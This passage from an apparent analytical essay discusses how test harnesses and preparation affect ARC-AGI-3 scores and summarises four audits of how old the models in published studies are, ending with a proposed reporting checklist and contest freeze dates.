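The Schema score means much less. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write a program that simulates the game, test it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They ran Sol on each game and, if it scored below 80, ran it again with more reasoning and kept the better score. They reported the result themselves, and only on public games, which anyone can study in advance. To show how little a public score proves, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on these games by replaying human players' moves.

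The ARC Prize Foundation has good evidence that a harness can be too specialised. Researchers at Duke University built one around three public games, and the foundation tried it on other games. On a variant of one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, the model scored 0% both ways. The foundation concluded that such results measure the harness designers' skill more than the model's general ability, and it kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard.

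### Two official harnesses

By September, ARC Prize was reporting two scores for some models, one for each of two setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and a Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The scores below are for the semi-private games. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from that post and the others from Faisal, who gives no adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2.

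| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

The harness affects the gaps between models as well as their scores. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points under the Standard harness but by only 2.5 points with the adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score of the three under the Standard harness. These scores don't show whether it would also lead with an adapter, though it would have little room to do so because GPT-6.2 Astra already has the maximum score.

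Reasoning effort affected GPT-6 Astra's score much more under the Standard harness than with the adapter. Under the Standard harness, the model scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards. Extra effort presumably helps more under the Standard harness because the model has to redo much more of its thinking after each move. The Standard run also cost less at maximum effort ($26,098) than at medium ($48,090), because the model finished in fewer moves.

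The advantage of the Standard harness is that every developer's model gets the same software, but that software can suit one model better than another. A model trained to keep its earlier reasoning will do worse when the harness discards that reasoning. Human players, whose moves set the standard for the score, remember their plans from one move to the next.

The adapter score is probably the better guide for a customer who can use the same settings. But the adapter works differently for each developer, and the testers can't read the hidden reasoning it preserves. ARC Prize sensibly publishes both scores, but comparing one model's adapter score with another's Standard score would be misleading. The rise from 7.8% in July to 99.9% in September reflects both a better model and a more helpful harness. Under the Standard harness, the September score was 62.7%, still a very large gain in about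 two months.

The harness affects the contest's scores too. The organisers set the hardware and the time limit, but each team writes its own software, so the scores compare whole systems, as in the system track that Cruz and Aji propose.

For the same reason, nobody can say whether the open winner of the game contest was better than GPT-6.2 Astra. The winner scored 72.56%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the Standard harness and 100% with the adapter. Tufa Labs built its system for these games, while the Standard harness is meant to test a model that hasn't been prepared for them. The private and semi-private games also differ, and either set may be harder.

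### Preparing for a known format

The preview contest in the summer of 2025 shows why an ARC-AGI-3 score should not be read as a measure of general capability. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that learned to predict which moves would change the picture and then tried those moves. It scored 12.58%, while the best commercial models scored at most 0.50% when the full test came out seven months later. The preview used only three hidden games, which may have been easier. But StochasticGoose could only play such games, while the commercial models could write software and answer medical questions.

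Commercial developers may have prepared for the puzzles too. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation noticed that the model matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC-AGI does. The testers had given it only numbers and had never mentioned ARC-AGI or colours. Chollet and colleagues think that models have trained on large amounts of ARC-like data, by accident or on purpose, though they can't tell how much this has raised the scores.

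A developer can prepare this way without a leak by having a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then training on the successful attempts. Contest teams openly do much the same, and NVARC relied heavily on artificial puzzles in 2025. *LLM Olympiad* proposes hiding the task types to make this harder.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. One entrant who won a milestone prize in June found that scores on the public games did not predict leaderboard scores well, according to ARC Prize (2026). This is some evidence that the difference matters. But the semi-private games have been passing through commercial developers' servers since March. If a developer kept and used them, its later models would have an advantage that no contest entry has on the private set. Nobody has shown that this happened.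 Running an open system on both sets would show whether one is easier, which would make the two tracks easier to compare.

### Open methods at a low cost

The leaderboard gives an earlier and higher estimate of what AI can do, but it reveals little about how the systems do it. Contest winners must publish their code, and later teams have used it. In 2024, a team called the ARChitects did well with test-time training, in which a program adjusts its own parameters to a puzzle's examples before answering. NVARC built on the ARChitects' system to win in 2025.

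In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger combined NVARC's published program with their own, AlexNot, which searches for a short program that reproduces a puzzle's examples and uses no neural network. AlexNot alone scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, far below the winning score. Two people could build and test it because NVARC's work was free to use.

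The June milestone made methods public four months before the contest's deadline, so any rival could read them. The winner, Tufa Labs' "The Duck", used a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which played by writing and running short programs. Tufa Labs reported to ARC Prize that hand-made tools had made the model worse, and that the gains came from better underlying models and from showing the model the game as an image as well as text.

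By November, entrants were using much larger models. Frieder ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters, and had to compress it heavily to fit the contest's hardware. For the puzzles, several copies of the model wrote and tested programs separately, and another step inspected and revised their answers. For the games, each copy tested its guesses about the rules with a few moves at a time. It saved confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, so it could consult them after the conversation had grown too long. The files served a similar purpose to the memory that OpenAI had found missing from the official harness.

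Frieder's best entries scored 87.22% on the puzzles and 75.56% on the games on the contest's provisional public leaderboards. Frieder concludes that there is "no silver bullet" and that the scores came from many improvements together. This makes it difficult to attribute the rise in the winning ARC-AGI-2 score, from 24% to 91% in a year, to progress in the entrants' methods. Some of the rise must come from the open-weight models that companies such as Alibaba, Qwen's developer, released in the meantime. The rise is still progress in what anyone can run offline.

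*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a lower-scoring system, which got 16.53% on the hidden games, and argues that the main difficulty is perceiving what is on the grid rather than planning moves. The foundation had concluded from the Duke experiment that perception was not what held frontier models back. Both conclusions could be right, because contest entries have to use smaller models.

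The contest also produced systems that cost little to run. The 2026 winner of the puzzle contest had a budget of cents per puzzle and beat 54%, a score that had cost about $30 a puzzle a year earlier. On the games, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, while nine hours on the contest's processor would cost $45 at $5 an hour, which is a high estimate. Neither figure includes the cost of developing the system, which the contest spread over thousands of teams, most of which won nothing.

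Since the winning programs are public and run offline, the foundation can also run the 2026 winner on new games in 2027 to link the two years' results.

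## How old the models in published studies are

A yearly contest such as ARC Prize's can leave a new model without a score for thirteen months. Research papers, another common source of independent tests, can take longer. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* gives the example of a randomised trial from Oxford by Bean and colleagues, which found that chatbots often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how people asked their questions. The newest of the three models in the trial was OpenAI's GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024. The trial was published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.2.

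GPT-4o was then about 21 months old. This is the model age at publication, the time from the release of the newest model a study tested to the study's publication. Four audits in 2026 measured it, or something close to it, across thousands of papers.

*Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor, covers 18,574 papers that tested named language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. For *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared models with each other or with a standard, about three quarters of them on health. Gabashvili also cites an analysis by Kim, Landman and Sundaram of 5,343 medical papers.

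| Audit | Period | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Lag* | January 2022 to April 2026 | Capability gap between the best model tested and the best available at the time of the test | Median 10.45 points, growing by 4.07 a year |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | January 2023 to June 2026 | Time from the latest release of the newest model family named to publication | Mean rose from 1.33 to 6.08 quarters |
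| Gabashvili | 2023 to November 2026 | Time from the release of the newest model tested to publication | Median 474 days |
| Kim and colleagues, as cited by Gabashvili | Not given | Age of the newest model tested, at publication | Median 14.2 months |

The last three results are similar, since 6.08 quarters is about 18 months and 474 days is 15.6 months. Gabashvili's health papers alone have a median of 14.2 months, the same as Kim and colleagues found. These audits draw on much of the same medical literature, so their agreement mainly shows that the measurements are repeatable and is weaker evidence about other fields.

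### The gap in capability

Age is a crude measure of how outdated a model is. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, but Opus was clearly stronger. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each paper, they calculated

gap = ECI of the best model available on the test date − ECI of the best model the paper tested

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, identified the models tested in each paper from the title and abstract. The gap between those models and the frontier could be calculated for 12,668 papers. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The frontier advanced by an average of 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap equals about ten months of progress. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year, which means the models in papers were improving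 at about two thirds of the frontier's pace.

The gap did not grow steadily. The median was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 in 2024, and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. The gap probably fell in 2024 because many of the 2023 papers tested GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was already out, and by 2024 more researchers had moved to GPT-4, which was still close to the frontier. The figure of 4.07 is the slope of a straight line fitted to an uneven trend, so it would be a poor basis for predicting next year's gap.

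The size of the gap also depends on an assumption about test dates. Only 877 of the 4,757 full texts that the software could process stated when the test took place. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that it took place 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. They chose 180 days because it is roughly the usual time from submission to publication. This leaves no time between testing the model and submitting the paper for researchers to analyse the results and write them up.

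If a test took place earlier than assumed, the best models available at the time were weaker, so the 180-day assumption probably makes the gap too large. With an assumed lag of 365 days, the median gap falls to 3.83 points, close to the median of 3.52 for the 746 papers that stated a test date and had a usable score.

*Frontier Lag* doesn't explain the low figure for those 746 papers, and earlier testing is unlikely to be the only reason. A one-year lag would put the test before the model's release in 5,359 cases, so the audit had to move those dates forward. The papers with full texts also lean towards 2023 and 2024, and the gap in 2024 was very small. Authors who report a test date may also choose their models more carefully. The 3.52 figure is therefore more reliable, but it comes from an unusual group of papers.

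The gap on the day of publication matters more to someone reading a new paper than the gap on the day of the test. Assuming no lag, the median gap in the audit is 14.84 points.

Vague model names add more uncertainty. Many papers identify the model only as "ChatGPT", which has run on many models. The audit counts these as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest candidate with a score. In 189 such papers, the full text named the actual model, and in 119 of those the model was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Leaving out every paper with an unspecified "ChatGPT" lowers the median gap from 10.45 to 7.49. The most generous assumption, that each paper used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time, lowers it to 2.21. The typical paper was behind the frontier under every assumption, but how far behind is much less certain.

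The first public version of *Frontier Lag*, from May 2026, gave a median gap of 10.85 and growth of 5.53 points a year. It also attributed about a quarter of the gap to peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal accepts it, and three quarters to other causes. The September version withdraws this split because general figures on publishing delays can't show how much of the gap those delays caused. The split was also hard to interpret because the audit measures the gap on the assumed test date, before peer review begins.

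### One paper's timeline

Going by Gabashvili's medians, a journal typically receives a manuscript 299 days after the release of the newest model tested in it, and publishes the article online 137 days later. A paper about GPT-5 that followed this timeline would have come out in October 2026.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 126 | 11 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |
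| 259 | 23 April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Pro |
| 299 | 2 June 2026 | The journal receives the manuscript |
| 336 | 9 July 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 436 | 17 October 2026 | The journal publishes the article |

GPT-5.2 came out almost six months before the paper was submitted. If peer review had taken no time, the paper would have appeared on 2 June, when GPT-5 already had at least two successors.

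The capability gap for this paper depends on when the test took place. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and was at or near the frontier when it came out, so a test in the first few weeks would have a gap close to zero. If the authors didn't state the date, the method in *Frontier Lag* would place the test on 20 April 2026, 180 days before publication. At its average pace, the frontier would have moved about 9 points by then. On the day of publication the gap would be at least 12.5 points, because Claude Fable 5, released in June, has an ECI of 162.5.

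### How much of the delay is peer review

Gabashvili found usable submission dates for 545 journal articles. In 77% of them, more time passed between the model's release and the journal's receipt of the manuscript than between receipt and publication.

Gabashvili also checked whether the model's developer had released a successor by the submission and publication dates. Of 494 articles published after a successor's release, 398 (80.6%) had also been submitted after it. Among the 538 articles with the necessary dates, instant peer review would have reduced the share describing an already superseded model from 92% to 74%.

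Most of the extra delay in the slowest papers also came before submission. For each year, Gabashvili compared the quarter of articles with the oldest models to the quarter with the newest. The models in the first group were on average 719 days older at publication, and 606 days of that difference already existed when the journals received the manuscripts.

These figures probably understate the effect of peer review somewhat, because the receipt date is the one recorded by the journal that published the article. If other journals rejected the paper first, the months they spent reviewing it count as time before submission. Only about a third of the journal articles had a receipt date, and those articles may not be typical.

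Researchers post preprints online without waiting for peer review. The median model age was 218 days when they posted a preprint and 299 days when a journal received a manuscript. After adjustment for the year and how Gabashvili had found the papers, the average difference was 109 days. Peer review at the publishing journal can't explain this difference, because it hadn't started. But the preprints and journal articles were mostly different studies, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after further adjustment for research field, model and evaluation method.

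*Frontier Lag* shows that researchers often tested a weaker model when a better one was available. In 4,014 papers, the developer had released a stronger model of the same family by the assumed test date, and within 90 days of releasing the one the researchers used. For example, a paper might test GPT-4o mini but not GPT-4o. The stronger model typically scored 12.63 points higher on the ECI, but the median difference on another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, was zero.

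Cost is one plausible reason. According to *Frontier Lag*, for the same amount of text, running a frontier reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much as running a smaller model from the same developer. Gabashvili suggests other reasons, such as waiting for institutional approval, coordinating with collaborators and formatting manuscripts. None of the audits measured how much each reason contributes. Gabashvili checked whether evaluations that were complex or relied on human judges used models that were older at submission, and found no clear sign of it. But the type of judge was unknown for 410 of the 688 publications in that analysis.

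### Why randomised trials tested older models

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to groups, for example doctors with and without an AI assistant. Such trials are usually the strongest evidence about whether a tool helps. In the audit by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, the median trial tested a model released seven quarters before publication, compared with one quarter for the median preprint.

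Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials test older models more because of which models researchers choose than because trials take longer. They call a model family discontinued if it had received no new release since the start of 2024. About 62% of the trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, the trials' models were no older than those in other kinds of study. They conclude that researchers could close much of the age gap by choosing newer models.

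The measure does not fully support this conclusion. The audit detects model families from titles and abstracts, and dates each family by its latest release before the paper appeared. Two papers that name the same family and come out in the same quarter therefore get the same lag, even if one study took three months and the other three years. For a slow trial of GPT-4, the audit may use the release date of a version that may not have existed when the trial took place.

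The measure also doesn't distinguish a slow trial from a poor choice of model. Suppose researchers began a trial of GPT-3.5 in January 2023, when it was the model behind ChatGPT, and published it in 2025. The audit would count it under a discontinued family, although the researchers had chosen a current model. The 62% probably includes some trials like this. The comparison among families still in development includes only 22 trials, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that it doesn't rule out an effect of the trials' length.

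Their suggestions would help in either case. Researchers could name the newest available model when they register a trial and allow for a later change, or design the trial so that the model can be replaced.

### Did the lag keep growing in 2026?

Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the lag was still growing in the second quarter of 2026. In Gabashvili's data, the median model age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 482 in 2024 and 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026.

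Much of this disagreement probably comes from comparing a mean with a median. In Gabashvili's data, the median age fell in 2026, but the oldest models were much older than in 2025. A quarter of publications involved a model more than 819 days old in 2025 and more than 1,048 days old in 2026. A tenth involved a model more than 996 days old in 2025 and more than 1,295 days old in 2026.

The median and the mean can move in opposite directions. Suppose five papers in one year test models aged 100, 300, 550, 800 and 1,000 days. Both the median and the mean are 550 days. If the next year's ages are 100, 300, 530, 1,050 and 1,300 days, the median falls to 530 but the mean rises to 656. Gabashvili doesn't give yearly means, but the mean probably rose in 2026 in the same way.

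The old models that raise the mean are mostly ones that researchers keep using after development has ended. A discontinued family gets one quarter older every quarter, so the mean lag rises unless researchers keep switching to newer ones. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that if the mix of families had stayed as it was in 2023, the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026, compared with the actual 6.08. They conclude that researchers' moves to newer families offset about 56% of the ageing.

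The fall in the median may not mean much either. For journal articles, Gabashvili's median was 564 days in 2025 and 569 in 2026. For preprints it fell from 307 days to 228, but there were only 17 preprints in 2025. Gabashvili also changed how papers were found, mostly using existing reviews for 2023 and 2024 but almost entirely new searches for 2026. Among the papers found through searches, the median still fell slightly, from 537 days to 523, so the change in method doesn't explain the levelling off.

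Even if the typical age has stopped rising, papers can still fall further behind in capability. In Gabashvili's data, the share of papers published after a successor model's release rose from 91.9% in 2025 to 97.0% in 2026. In *Frontier Lag*, the capability gap was growing by about 3 points a year among papers published from 2025 onwards, but the audit covers 2026 only up to early April.

### What an old result is still good for

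Gringras and Salahshoor write that a result is not less true because the model tested is behind the frontier. If GPT-4o answered 70% of a set of medical questions correctly in 2024, that remains true after OpenAI releases a better model. A hospital that still uses the older model needs to know how well it works. Old results also provide a baseline for measuring progress. Gabashvili warns against treating a model's newness as a mark of quality, because this could discourage researchers from repeating earlier studies or testing older models on purpose. A newer model also isn't necessarily better at the task being tested.

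Some findings concern people more than models. In the Oxford trial, much of the trouble came from how people phrased their questions. A newer model might respond with better questions, or people might still leave out important symptoms. The trial's results don't show which would happen, but they identify a question that later researchers should test.

The problem is greater when a paper draws a conclusion about AI in general, such as "AI can't diagnose patients", which may be out of date before it appears in print. A narrower finding, such as "GPT-4o mini failed at this diagnosis task", can stay true for decades. *Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5% of abstracts draw general conclusions, after correcting for mistakes by the software that classified them. The odds of such a conclusion rose by 23% a year, enough to raise a share of 50% to about 55% in a year.

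Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear overall difference in the strength of the models tested between papers with negative conclusions about AI and those with positive ones. An old model may make a particular failure less informative about current systems, but their audit gives no reason to think that critical papers as a group are more outdated than favourable ones.

### A checklist for reporting

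Readers could deal with old models more easily if papers described their tests properly. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI.

| Part of the checklist | What authors would report |
|---|---|
| The model | Exact version, provider and means of access, and dates of the test |
| The comparison | Why they chose this model from its family, whether the paper is about the frontier or about models in ordinary use, and what they compared the model with |
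| The settings | Reasoning mode and effort, tools, surrounding software, and prompts |
| The conclusions | Sampling settings and number of runs, and whether the conclusions match the evidence |

Editors would reject without review any paper that lacked one of three core items: the exact model version, a stated scope that fits the model, and a statement of whether the model's reasoning mode was on. Many current papers would fail. Only 21.2% of the papers with full texts that tested a model capable of reasoning stated whether they had used that mode. Reporting all three items would take about two sentences in most papers, so it would add little work for authors.

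The date of the test should be a core item too. Without it, readers can't tell a deliberate test of an old model from a test of a current model that took two years to publish. Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume the date for most of their own sample. A separate specification for the checklist makes the date and the version conditions for review, but drops the other two core items. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two rules yet.

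Bin Tareaf and colleagues also want authors to report the version and date. In their audit, only half of the randomised trials that named a model specified its version. But they searched only titles and abstracts, so some of the other trials may give the version in the full text.

A checklist would make the lag visible but wouldn't reduce it. To reduce the lag, *Frontier Lag* recommends that funders pay for access to frontier models, and Gabashvili recommends that researchers release their results, code and test dates before formal publication.

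### What a freeze date would change

None of the four audits studied competitions, so they can't show that competitions produce more current results than papers do. They do identify problems that a competition's rules could address.

A freeze date sets a public deadline for models to enter. If the organisers also publish each model's exact version, readers can work out its age. If the newest entry came out two months before the freeze and the results appeared a month after it, that model would be three months old at publication, compared with a median of almost 17 months for the journal articles in Gabashvili's sample. Nobody would have to guess the test date, as Gringras and Salahshoor had to. Most of the checklist would also need to be completed only once for the whole contest, because the entries share the same tasks and, in a model track, the same test harness.

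The advantage depends on publishing the results quickly. CASC did this with its live results but not with its checked report. In Gabashvili's data, the models in conference papers were no newer than those in journal articles, with a median age of 509 days compared with 504.5.

A freeze date also doesn't ensure that anyone enters a new model, and a contest's other rules may keep the strongest models out, as the Konwinski Prize's rules did. Organisers who want to measure what the best AI systems can do have to choose current models deliberately and pay for them, as researchers do.
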